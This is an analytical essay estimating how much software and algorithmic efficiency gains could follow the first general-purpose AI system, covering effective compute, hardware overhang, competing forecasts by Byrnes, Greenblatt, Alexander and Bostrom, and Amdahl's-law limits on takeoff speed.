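# How much algorithmic progress could follow the first general-purpose AI system

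## What does the question ask, and how is algorithmic progress measured?

An AI system's ability depends on how much computation its makers use and how well their methods turn it into ability. Engineers have kept improving these methods, and they would have little reason to stop once someone had built a system able to do most intellectual work. How much more the methods could improve on the same chips depends on how good they already are by then. A system that reached general ability through crude methods and a vast amount of computation would leave a lot of room for improvement, while one that relied on decades of refinement might leave little. This matters outside engineering because the system could do much of the improvement itself, and new software doesn't require a new chip factory.

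The question grew out of writing on machine intelligence in the early 2010s. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) cites two works for the idea that software minds could improve as quickly as their underlying algorithms, one of which is Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reasoned that if intelligence becomes "an algorithmic problem", the history of older algorithms is evidence about future progress. She wanted to know whether those algorithms had improved smoothly or in jumps, whether early gains gave way to diminishing returns, and how much of the improvement came from large insights rather than later tinkering. In the fields she examined, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. She also warned against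 treating past rates as a forecast, because researchers might be more productive, more numerous and better funded after human-level AI.

### A first system without a date

The first general-purpose AI system is the earliest system that can do nearly all intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. This definition considers only ability, so a system would qualify even if it needed a warehouse of chips to do one scientist's job, and regardless of whether it came from today's language models or an approach nobody has tried yet.

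Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it was used mainly in technical papers. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system trained at great expense on every common office job might meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

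The disagreement became concrete in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and said that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that come without instructions and that people can solve in full. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that future observers might date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He was not making a formal declaration. At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that the term no longer has contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, since its puzzles are closed and rule-bound in a way the world is not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, found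 the result impressive but expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

Later statements have not settled the matter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in Abu Dhabi that AI is now mostly smarter than the smartest scientists, according to 24tv.ua (*Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*). The same article also says researchers complained that the hundreds of mathematical proofs OpenAI had published were very hard to follow. Business Standard lists Astra's scores as 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. Those scores seem low for a system said to do "nearly all intellectual work", but they are hard to interpret without knowing how skilled people do on the same tests. We can discuss what follows the first general-purpose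 system without fixing its date, but we have to allow for the possibility that it is a large language model much like the present ones.

### Hardware, data and algorithms

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a fixed amount of computation achieves. It is distinct from better hardware, which lets a laboratory buy more computation for the same money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which methods become three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. The whole reduction comes from software, since the chips are identical.

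Data is harder to separate out. Measures of computation already account for the amount of data, because a model that trains on twice as much text performs about twice as many operations. But better-chosen or artificially generated data can raise ability with no extra operations, and the usual ways of measuring efficiency count that gain as algorithmic progress. A writer for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, therefore thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer and prefers "software progress". The older term is still in use, and it covers data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar definition, which includes network architectures, training methods, data and the scaffolding around a system.

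Scaffolding is the software that surrounds a trained model and controls, for example, what it remembers between steps. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much scaffolding can matter. ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses, programs that connect a model to the test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. At the same maximum effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the Standard harness and 98.6% at a cost of $17,332 with the Provider Adapter harness. (The 99.9% that OpenAI publicised came from a lower effort setting.) In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) treats the gap as a reason to discount the headline score, which is fair when comparing companies' models.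 The gap still counts as algorithmic progress, though, because a better way of running the same model produced a higher score for less money.

### Measuring progress in units of compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Suppose a laboratory uses $10^{24}$ FLOP to train a model, and a year later a rival finds a recipe that reaches the same ability with $10^{23}$. The new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of ten, because the old one would need ten times as much compute to match it. If the rival now runs the new recipe with the full $10^{24}$ FLOP, the model should be about as capable as one trained with the old recipe on $10^{25}$. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithm's efficiency relative to a stated reference algorithm. With the old recipe as the reference, the rival's larger model has an effective compute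 of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

Grace explains that test scores are a problematic measure of progress because progress that slows down on one measure always speeds up on some other. For example, a translation program that gains one percentage point of accuracy at 90% has arguably become more useful than one that gains a point at 30%. To assess whether self-improvement would accelerate, she suggests measuring the output in the same units as the input, which is roughly what effective compute does.

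The tidy multiplier of ten hides an assumption, which is that the gain is the same for small training runs and large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, drop it and let the gain be a function, $f(C)$. Training with the new method on $C/f(C)$ operations then matches training with the old method on $C$. To see how $f$ can grow, take an invented case in which a model's error falls as $(C/C_0)^{-a}$ under the old method and as $(C/C_0)^{-b}$ under the new one, with $b$ larger than $a$ and $C_0$ a small starting budget. Setting the two errors equal gives

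$$f(C) = (C/C_0)^{1-a/b}.$$

If $a/b$ is 0.8, the gain is tenfold where the old method would use $10^5$ times the starting budget, and hundredfold where it would use $10^{10}$ times. The improvement is called scale-dependent because the same change in method produces a larger gain in a larger run.

Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of divergence when they compared Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with the earlier LSTM networks. Measuring each year's models against an LSTM may show efficiency climbing steeply as training budgets grow, while measuring the same models against an early Transformer may show almost no change. A figure for algorithmic progress is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with a scale and a baseline algorithm.

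### Catch-up and frontier progress

In 2012 an image-recognition network called AlexNet set a new standard for the field. By 2019 researchers could train an equally good network with one forty-fourth of the compute (Hernandez and Brown, cited in Gundlach et al.). This is catch-up progress, which means matching an earlier result with less compute. Frontier progress means achieving a result that nobody had reached before with any amount of compute.

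In the simplest case, a better method shifts the whole curve relating compute to capability, so a laboratory can either reach the same capability with less compute or reach a higher capability with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both how much the compute required for a given capability falls over time and how much the capability achieved with a given amount of training compute rises. For the second estimate, it compares models whose training compute is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of a reference level. When that level is also the most compute anyone can afford, the rise in capability is frontier progress.

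Some efficiency gains do not carry over to the frontier. The clearest example is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of a language model called BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities and needed about 3% of the compute. That counts as a catch-up gain of more than thirtyfold, but it depended on someone having already trained BERT, and the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. A laboratory at the frontier has no larger model to learn from. Some new methods also work well in small models but stop helping in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described this as common.

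After the first general-purpose system, catch-up progress would let more organisations build an equally capable system, and on smaller budgets. Frontier progress would produce more capable systems. If a model also took less compute to run, the same chips could run more copies of it at once. Catch-up is easier to measure because there is a known result to compare against, but drawing conclusions about the frontier from those measurements requires further argument.

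### Size and pace

"How much progress could follow?" contains a question about size and a question about pace. The size is the distance between the efficiency of the first system's algorithms and the efficiency limit, the best performance that any algorithm could get from a given amount of compute. Counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, it is

$$\text{size} = \log_{10}(\text{efficiency limit}) - \log_{10}(\text{efficiency of the first system}).$$

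The pace is how fast that distance shrinks.

The first system's capability does not determine how much algorithmic progress could follow it. Imagine two possible first systems, A and B, that perform equally well on every task. In this invented example, an old reference algorithm would need $10^{30}$ FLOP to match either system, and the best possible algorithm would need $10^{22}$.

| | System A | System B |
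|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | $10^{28}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Efficiency relative to the reference | $10^{2}$ | $10^{6}$ |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | $10^{30}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Efficiency limit relative to the reference | $10^{8}$ | $10^{8}$ |
| Size of the remaining gap | 6 orders of magnitude | 2 orders of magnitude |

A user could not tell the systems apart by their work. Yet A's makers got there by brute force, and software alone could in principle stretch their $10^{28}$ operations into an effective compute of $10^{36}$. B's makers, with their smaller budget, could reach $10^{32}$ and no more. (This treats efficiency as a single multiplier that holds at every scale, which scale-dependent improvements would upset.)

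Even a wide gap can take years to close. At a steady tenfold gain each year, A's makers would need six years to close it and B's would need two. A steady rate is a generous assumption, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements early. *Why AI may not foom*, an early forum essay, argues a pessimistic case. It treats an AI's intelligence as software quality multiplied by hardware, a rough forerunner of effective compute, and supposes that a general system arrives in 2080 after eighty years of research. If that system then does as much research each year as the whole field does, it adds one year's worth of quality to a stock of eighty, and quality takes around 58 years to double. The essay's weakness is that it measures quality by years of research, which are an input, rather than by results. On most of the estimates Epoch AI collects, the compute that language models need for a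 given ability has been falling severalfold each year, with human researchers supplying most of the effort.

The returns to research, written $r$, are a better way to connect effort with results. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, and if $r$ is 2, efficiency quadruples. System A's gap of six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings. Closing it would take a million times the research done up to that point if $r$ is 1, and a thousand times if $r$ is 2. Closing system B's gap would take a hundred times the research if $r$ is 1, and ten times if $r$ is 2.

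## Would the first general-purpose system be built on recent methods?

Systems A and B do the same work and differ only in how refined their algorithms were when they first ran. A common argument holds that the first general-purpose system would resemble A, whose algorithms could still be improved a lot. Many well-funded groups want to build such a system, so one of them will succeed soon after it becomes possible, using methods that are barely good enough. If the missing piece was an idea, someone must have had it recently, or the system would have been built sooner. The first system would therefore run on methods that nobody had had much time to improve.

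### Is "barely good enough" the same as new?

The argument assumes that laboratories promptly try promising methods at full scale, but they may not. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects the leading laboratories to avoid the risk of a new approach for as long as large language models keep improving with more computation. He expects them to go through the alternative proposals they already have only if that improvement stops. Meanwhile, an idea could go unused for years, as some have before. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 the field had largely abandoned his approach for hand-written rules, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer. The article also traces temporal-difference learning, a form of learning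 by trial and error, to work by Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto in the 1980s.

A method like that could have been published forty years ago and still have had very little serious work at scale. How much progress could follow depends more on how much work the method has had than on its age, because work uses up the easy improvements.

The phrase "barely good enough" also needs care, because it describes an algorithm and its hardware together. Let $C(t)$ be the largest training budget anyone can afford in year $t$, $E(t)$ the efficiency of the best algorithms, and $T$ the effective compute that general ability requires. The first system arrives when

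$$C(t)\,E(t) = T.$$

Systems A and B both only just meet this condition, but B's algorithms are far more refined than A's. So even if the first system only just works, we can't infer from that how refined its methods will be.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that hardware improves about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times. Together, these raise effective compute about elevenfold each year, with algorithms contributing a little under half of the rise when measured in orders of magnitude. They attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small changes that add up, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. If these trends produced the first general-purpose system, the last change might be a bigger training run or a slightly better choice of data, and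 its newest methods would be a small addition to those accumulated over the previous decade.

The remaining step, that a missing idea must be a new one, is the most secure of the three, although the idea could already have existed and gone unused. But one new idea does not make the whole system new. It leaves much room for improvement only if it determines a large part of the computation the system needs. Suppose a mature language model performs 90% of a system's operations and a new memory component performs 10%. Making the new component a hundred times as efficient would reduce the system's operations to 90.1% of the original number, a gain of only about 1.1 times. The gain could be much larger if the component changed how the rest of the system learned, for instance by letting the model learn the same skills from a thousandth of the data.

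### When computing power is already plentiful

In the formula above, a laboratory can always make up for a poor algorithm with more chips. But some ideas may be impossible to replace with any affordable amount of computation. Hardware keeps improving while researchers look for such an idea, as in Nick Bostrom's example of a key insight that eludes programmers for a long time.

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examines an argument that several AI researchers and commentators had made in different versions. The argument is that computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within several decades, software with human-level abilities would probably follow within two more decades, and human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. This assumes that good hardware soon brings good software, which is doubtful. Sandberg's summary of their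 talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Better hardware had helped in some fields, such as chess and computer vision, but better software had often produced bigger jumps.

Their explanation was a serial bottleneck. AI needs rare inventions, and researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. Ten thousand people working on a problem for one year probably cannot match a thousand working on it for ten.

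Shulman and Sandberg contrasted two kinds of arrival. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as the richest project can afford. Little will be left to run extra copies, and subsequent growth will depend on making more hardware. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will already be well beyond what is needed, so the developers can run many copies, or faster or larger versions, as soon as they have the software. This surplus is usually called a hardware overhang. For example, if computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software comes twenty years after the hardware was ready, a budget that would have paid for one copy at the earlier date will pay for about a thousand. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would probably lead to a gradual takeoff and a late one to a sharp takeoff, and that it is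 hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and gradual.

The contrast also affects how refined the first system's algorithms are likely to be. A laboratory that is short of chips has a strong reason to use less computation, so it will probably have made many of the easy efficiency improvements by the time it succeeds. A laboratory with a new idea and a thousand times the computing power it needs can first succeed with inefficient code. The software-limited case therefore combines an unrefined algorithm with a large supply of computation for improving it. But at full scale, the system would start far above the threshold rather than barely meeting it.

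Since 2010, the field has come to look more like Sandberg's hardware-limited case. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to figures cited by Genewein and colleagues, and ability has risen with them. But that case allows only a handful of copies of the system, which fits language models poorly. They take much more computation to train than to run, so even a developer that uses all its hardware for training can run many copies on it afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, while running the model takes about two. A hypothetical model with $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{14}$ training tokens would take $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, and could produce $3 \times 10^{14}$ tokens with the same number of operations. If a day of skilled work takes a million tokens,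 that is 300 million working days. Systems that reason at length use far more tokens per task, which would reduce that number, but probably not to the output of a handful of copies.

### A brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case that the first system will be built on a new idea, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety, does not count language models as generally intelligent. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can too. He predicts that language models will never pass this test, whatever their developers add to them, but he does not defend that prediction in the essay. By early 2026 he acknowledged that language-model agents had probably gone further than he would have guessed, but he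 still expected them to struggle in areas that no human had explored.

Byrnes expects them to be replaced by a paradigm built around what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, consisting of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and evolution changed fairly little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used the same brain design to invent farming, science and computers, which have no obvious connection with survival on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex does it. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and unfamiliar learning algorithm exists and that someone will eventually find it.

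If so, it is fair to ask why decades of work and billions of dollars have not uncovered it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields with so much money to be made, but he cites a few simple ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for cause and effect, which cleared up decades of confusion among researchers. These cases show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they are little evidence of how likely that is in a field as crowded as AI.

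Byrnes then estimates that a system with human-level ability and speed would need about one consumer gaming GPU for training as well as for running. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. He also estimates that it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the point where the paradigm is clearly relevant to general intelligence to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, envisages millions of person-years for the same transition. Byrnes expects the transition to take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run passes both points.

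Byrnes thinks so little research would be needed because a brain-like system would not rely on imitation as language models do. Language models get most of their ability from copying human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and he thinks anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing original intellectual work. He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that level took very little more. He also cannot identify an obstacle that would hold the paradigm at an intermediate level for long.

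On Byrnes's account, the first general-purpose system would be built on recent methods that are already efficient and need little further research. He expects researchers to make the obvious savings in computation early, while the paradigm still looks irrelevant, because nobody would wait through a year-long training run if a few months' work could shorten it. Much of the improvement he expects beyond human level comes from more artificial neurons, higher speed and more copies, which use additional hardware rather than better algorithms. He also expects better motivation and ways for copies to merge what they learn, which would count as algorithmic progress, but he does not estimate how much they would add on a fixed set of chips.

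### Would a new paradigm arrive all at once?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks the new paradigm would arrive more gradually. He argues that someone will have a worse version before anyone has a complete one, and that it will first become useful on a very large cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the worse version with language models and imitation learning, making it part of the existing trend, though he accepts that this might steepen the trend.

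Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core implies a short period of research. He estimates that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. He also reads the history of board games differently from Byrnes. Programs for chess and Go took years to pass through the range of human skill, and some got close to the best players by using human games and rules of thumb. He estimates that even for AlphaZero's family of programs, going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much compute.

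For general AI he expects slower returns, around 1.2 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute at the point where systems match the best people. His board-game comparison covers a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which at that rate would require between four and five orders of magnitude more compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the rounded figure that Genewein and colleagues use, this would take between four and five years, assuming the AI systems did nothing to speed it up. Byrnes allows two years for a larger gain. Neither man has direct evidence, because nobody has yet built the paradigm they disagree about.

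Evolution gives another reason to expect useful partial versions. It works by small changes that must each survive selection, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements that each helped when they appeared. An engineer who copied some of them would presumably get some of the benefit. But one improvement could account for most of the value. Engineers may also rediscover the parts in a different order than evolution added them, in which case the parts may do nothing useful until the last one is in place.

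Byrnes replies to Greenblatt that AI researchers already know about most of the brain's other components, such as learning from rewards and from prediction errors, and that a version without the missing core would do nothing language models can't already do. He also thinks that adding imitation would hinder the new kind of learning. His argument is consistent, but it requires partial versions of the core to be useless at every scale. Enormous data centres already exist, so anyone with a method that worked but needed a thousand times the ideal amount of compute could run it and would have a strong incentive to do so. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger on this point, unless the cortex's design turns out to work only when complete.

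The two views lead to very different amounts of later progress, even though the first system's core idea is new in both. Greenblatt's central obstacle is a system that initially needs about a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Matching the brain's efficiency would take three orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, and more could be possible beyond that. Ajeya Cotra uses a similar number in one method of a forecast that Byrnes discusses in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. The method multiplies the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime by a factor for how inefficient computers are by comparison, with a distribution centred on 1,000. Cotra gives this method little weight. Both figures are round guesses about algorithms that do not exist, so their agreement is only weak support.

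### How old are the ingredients of current systems?

The first general-purpose system might be built on mature methods. The leading models of 2026 descend from the transformer, which thousands of researchers have worked on since its introduction in 2017. If the first general-purpose system is a better version of these models, it will inherit that work.

Alexander lists the landmark discoveries behind language models, and most of the dates below are his. His list has no separate entry for large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, dates the "age of scaling" from 2020, the year of GPT-3. Alexander also leaves out tool use, which lets a model search the web, run programs and act on the results. OpenAI taught a version of GPT-3 to browse the web in 2021 and added plugins to ChatGPT in 2023.

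| Ingredient | Approximate date | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer neural networks | 1967 | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 years |
| Large-scale pretraining | 2020 | 6 years |
| Tool use by language models | 2021–2023 | 3 to 5 years |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 4 years |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 2024 | 2 years |

The last row concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. From 2024, developers used it to train models to reason through a problem in many written steps before answering, which also let them improve answers by using more computation on each one. The general technique is decades old, but its use on language models at this scale is recent. Within about a year, models trained this way were beating people with doctorates on difficult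 science questions. One would expect such quick gains from a young method, although they also reflect how much money laboratories put into it.

Tool use and the surrounding software look young for a similar reason. Changing how Astra's harness handled memory sharply raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 and lowered the cost. Such a large gain would be unlikely if engineers had already found the best ways to run the model. Pretraining is the most mature of the main ingredients, but at six or nine years old it is still young compared with most technologies, and its efficiency was still improving severalfold a year.

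The table may also be missing ingredients that have not been invented yet. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, once training ends, so the model does not learn from its work as an employee does. AI systems that do learn from experience tend to need a lot of it. Transformer's article compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions in simulation. If a general-purpose system has to learn quickly on the job, it will depend on a method that is new when the system arrives, even if its other ingredients are old.

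A general-purpose system built from a language model would therefore combine an extensively developed base with several newer parts. Genewein and colleagues write that the likely architecture of human-level AI is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". They also say that progress under the current paradigm could reach natural limits by the end of the decade.

### How long until the next paradigm?

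Alexander disagrees with sceptics, who often conclude from such limits that general-purpose AI must be far away. He first asks how different a new paradigm would have to be from existing methods. He treats AI methods as a family tree and looks for the most recent ancestor that language models would share with a general-purpose system. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the first such system might use deep learning but not language models. Marcus would combine ideas from deep learning with something else. In both cases, the new system would reuse many existing techniques, including much of what engineers know about training large neural networks.

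For the waiting time, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if $t$ years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the probability of waiting at least $x$ more years for the next is

$$P(\text{wait} \geq x) = \frac{t}{t+x}.$$

The median wait equals $t$, which is nine years for a breakthrough as large as the transformer and sixteen for one as large as deep learning. There is a 25% chance that the wait will be shorter than $t/3$, which is three years for the first and a little over five for the second. These figures match Alexander's, and he points out that they are about as short as the forecasts of people who expect language models to be enough. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer, which he doesn't mention.

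A rule that uses only the date of the last breakthrough is weak evidence. Alexander regards its estimate as an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers is growing faster than ever and AI systems will increasingly help them. Sandberg's serial bottleneck is a reason to doubt this, since extra researchers do little to speed up discoveries that have to come one after another.

If the first general-purpose system is built on new methods, much less work could have gone into them than had gone into the transformer when ChatGPT appeared. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that the data centres exist, a laboratory willing to commit to a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. The resulting system would probably rely heavily on brute force,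 as Greenblatt expects.

Alexander nevertheless thinks the best forecast is that progress would continue from wherever language models stopped and at the same rate, because earlier paradigms took over when their predecessors could no longer turn scale into results efficiently. That is a reasonable account of the past, but it fits less well with his point about compute. A method that received a full-sized data centre in its first year would have had less refinement than its predecessors, so researchers might improve it unusually fast.

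Several groups are working on alternatives to language models. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which learn to predict the effects of actions and can be used for planning. A robot running V-JEPA 2, an early world model from Meta, learned to move objects it had not seen before. The demonstration covers a narrow set of physical tasks. Transformer's article notes that language models may reach general intelligence before any alternative matures.

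Language models might also help researchers find a better architecture. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes Altman as betting that researchers will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, and suggesting that they use AI to look for it. Marcus reads this as an admission that scaling will not produce general intelligence, but in the quoted words Altman predicts a large gain without claiming that general-purpose AI depends on it.

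If people find the new architecture before they build the first general-purpose system, and it supplies the missing ability, that system will use a recent method. Genewein and colleagues consider the opposite order, with a paradigm shift as one way AI could advance after reaching human level. The first system would then be a highly refined language model, and the new architecture would add to the algorithmic progress that followed.

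## How does it matter which subproblems prove hard?

A system that can do nearly all intellectual work needs many separate abilities, including learning on the job, picking up new skills from a few examples, finishing long tasks without a fatal mistake and telling good work from bad. Researchers are unlikely to achieve all of these at once, and the one that takes longest will affect how they build the rest.

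Suppose the hard subproblem is learning on the job. Engineers might find no substitute for it and spend the years before someone finds a good method refining everything else. Ability would then jump when the method arrived, and most of the remaining inefficiency would be in the new method. Or engineers might work around the problem, for instance by having the system reread a huge pile of notes before each task. General ability would then come earlier but require a lot of computation, and a proper method, if someone later found one, could eliminate most of it. There might also be neither a good method nor a substitute, which would limit what the system could do however refined its other parts became.

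### The last key insight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the classic account of a late solution in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asks how long an AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it, and writes the pace as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" because it provides no way to measure any of the three quantities. It does separate effort from difficulty, since a system can improve quickly because many people are working on it or because it is easy to improve.

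Recalcitrance needn't rise steadily. Bostrom compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges go in easily, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. Something similar could happen with AI if "one key insight long eludes programmers". Everything else would be ready by the time someone had the insight, so the AI might jump from below human level to radically above it. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay, describes the same possibility, in which an insight turns brute-force pattern matchers into true intelligence.

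A toy model shows why ability would jump. Let a system's performance on a project equal that of its weakest ability,

$$P = \min(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n),$$

and suppose that it scores 90 or more on everything except learning on the job, where it scores 20. Its overall performance is 20. A method that raises the weak score to 90 raises the whole system to 90 at once, and after that no single improvement can do much.

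The model assumes that engineers refined the other parts while they waited. Bostrom discusses a possible exception, brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. The hard step there could be scanning a brain in enough detail. If scanning came last and computing power was plentiful, engineers would have had little reason to make the emulation software efficient, so easy efficiency gains would remain after the first emulation ran. He expects recalcitrance to plummet at that point and to rise again once programmers have made the obvious improvements. By contrast, companies sell language models, so they have a strong reason to cut the models' costs long before the models are fully general.

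Besides a late insight, Bostrom offers two reasons to think that improving an AI's algorithms could be easy near human level. An AI might have a specialised part and a general-purpose part and use whichever gives the better answer, so improvements to the general part would go unnoticed until it overtook the other. People may also overlook progress in systems that still seem stupid to them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, points out that both of these are about mistaking low recalcitrance for high. Only the late insight would make recalcitrance low, and the commenter thinks that this rarely happens on a large scale and that the same possibility could be raised about any project. The criticism is fair, though Bostrom claims only that low recalcitrance is possible and that the difficulty is hard to predict.

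He relies more on gains that need no better algorithm. An AI that read like a ten-year-old but at machine speed could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks, and so know far more than any person. In another comment on the guide, a reader asks why such a machine would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Developers did roughly this, training language models on enormous amounts of text years before anyone claimed that the models could match skilled people, so most of this gain had already been made by then.

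### What the hard part costs

A jump in ability says little about how much algorithmic progress remains after it. That depends partly on how the system's computation divides among its parts. If one part takes a fraction $p$ of the cost and becomes $s$ times cheaper, the whole system becomes cheaper by a factor of

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If the part takes 60% of the cost and becomes 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of $1/(0.4 + 0.006)$, or about 2.5. The other 40% then makes up nearly all of the remaining cost. The table gives the factor for other shares of the cost.

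| Hard part's share of the cost | Part becomes 10 times cheaper | Part becomes 100 times cheaper | Part becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Suppose instead that the new part of the first system is crude and everything else is close to its best. If the new part takes 60% of the computation, perfecting it would reduce the total by less than half an order of magnitude. A reduction of two orders of magnitude would be possible only if the new part took at least 99%. So the sudden arrival that Bostrom describes could leave rather little room for algorithmic progress afterwards, although the system might still become much more powerful through extra hardware.

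The formula leaves out any savings a better learning method brings to the other parts. It also measures the resources needed to do the same work, so it doesn't count improvements that make new kinds of work possible.

### Many small improvements or a few deep ones

The idea of a missing insight requires that a single insight can be worth a lot. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, in blog posts later collected as a book. Hanson argued that what we call intelligence is mostly a large stock of tools, facts and techniques, which each add a little and come from many people in many places. He accepted that machines would help improve machines, but doubted that one project with one good idea could outgrow the rest of the world.

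One of his reasons was that people have had self-improving tools for a long time. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help build still better ones, but no explosion followed. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example that helps explain why. Suppose Google makes searching the web 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with a very small $p$. An AI that could do every part of a researcher's job would have a $p$ close to 1, so the feedback would be far stronger.

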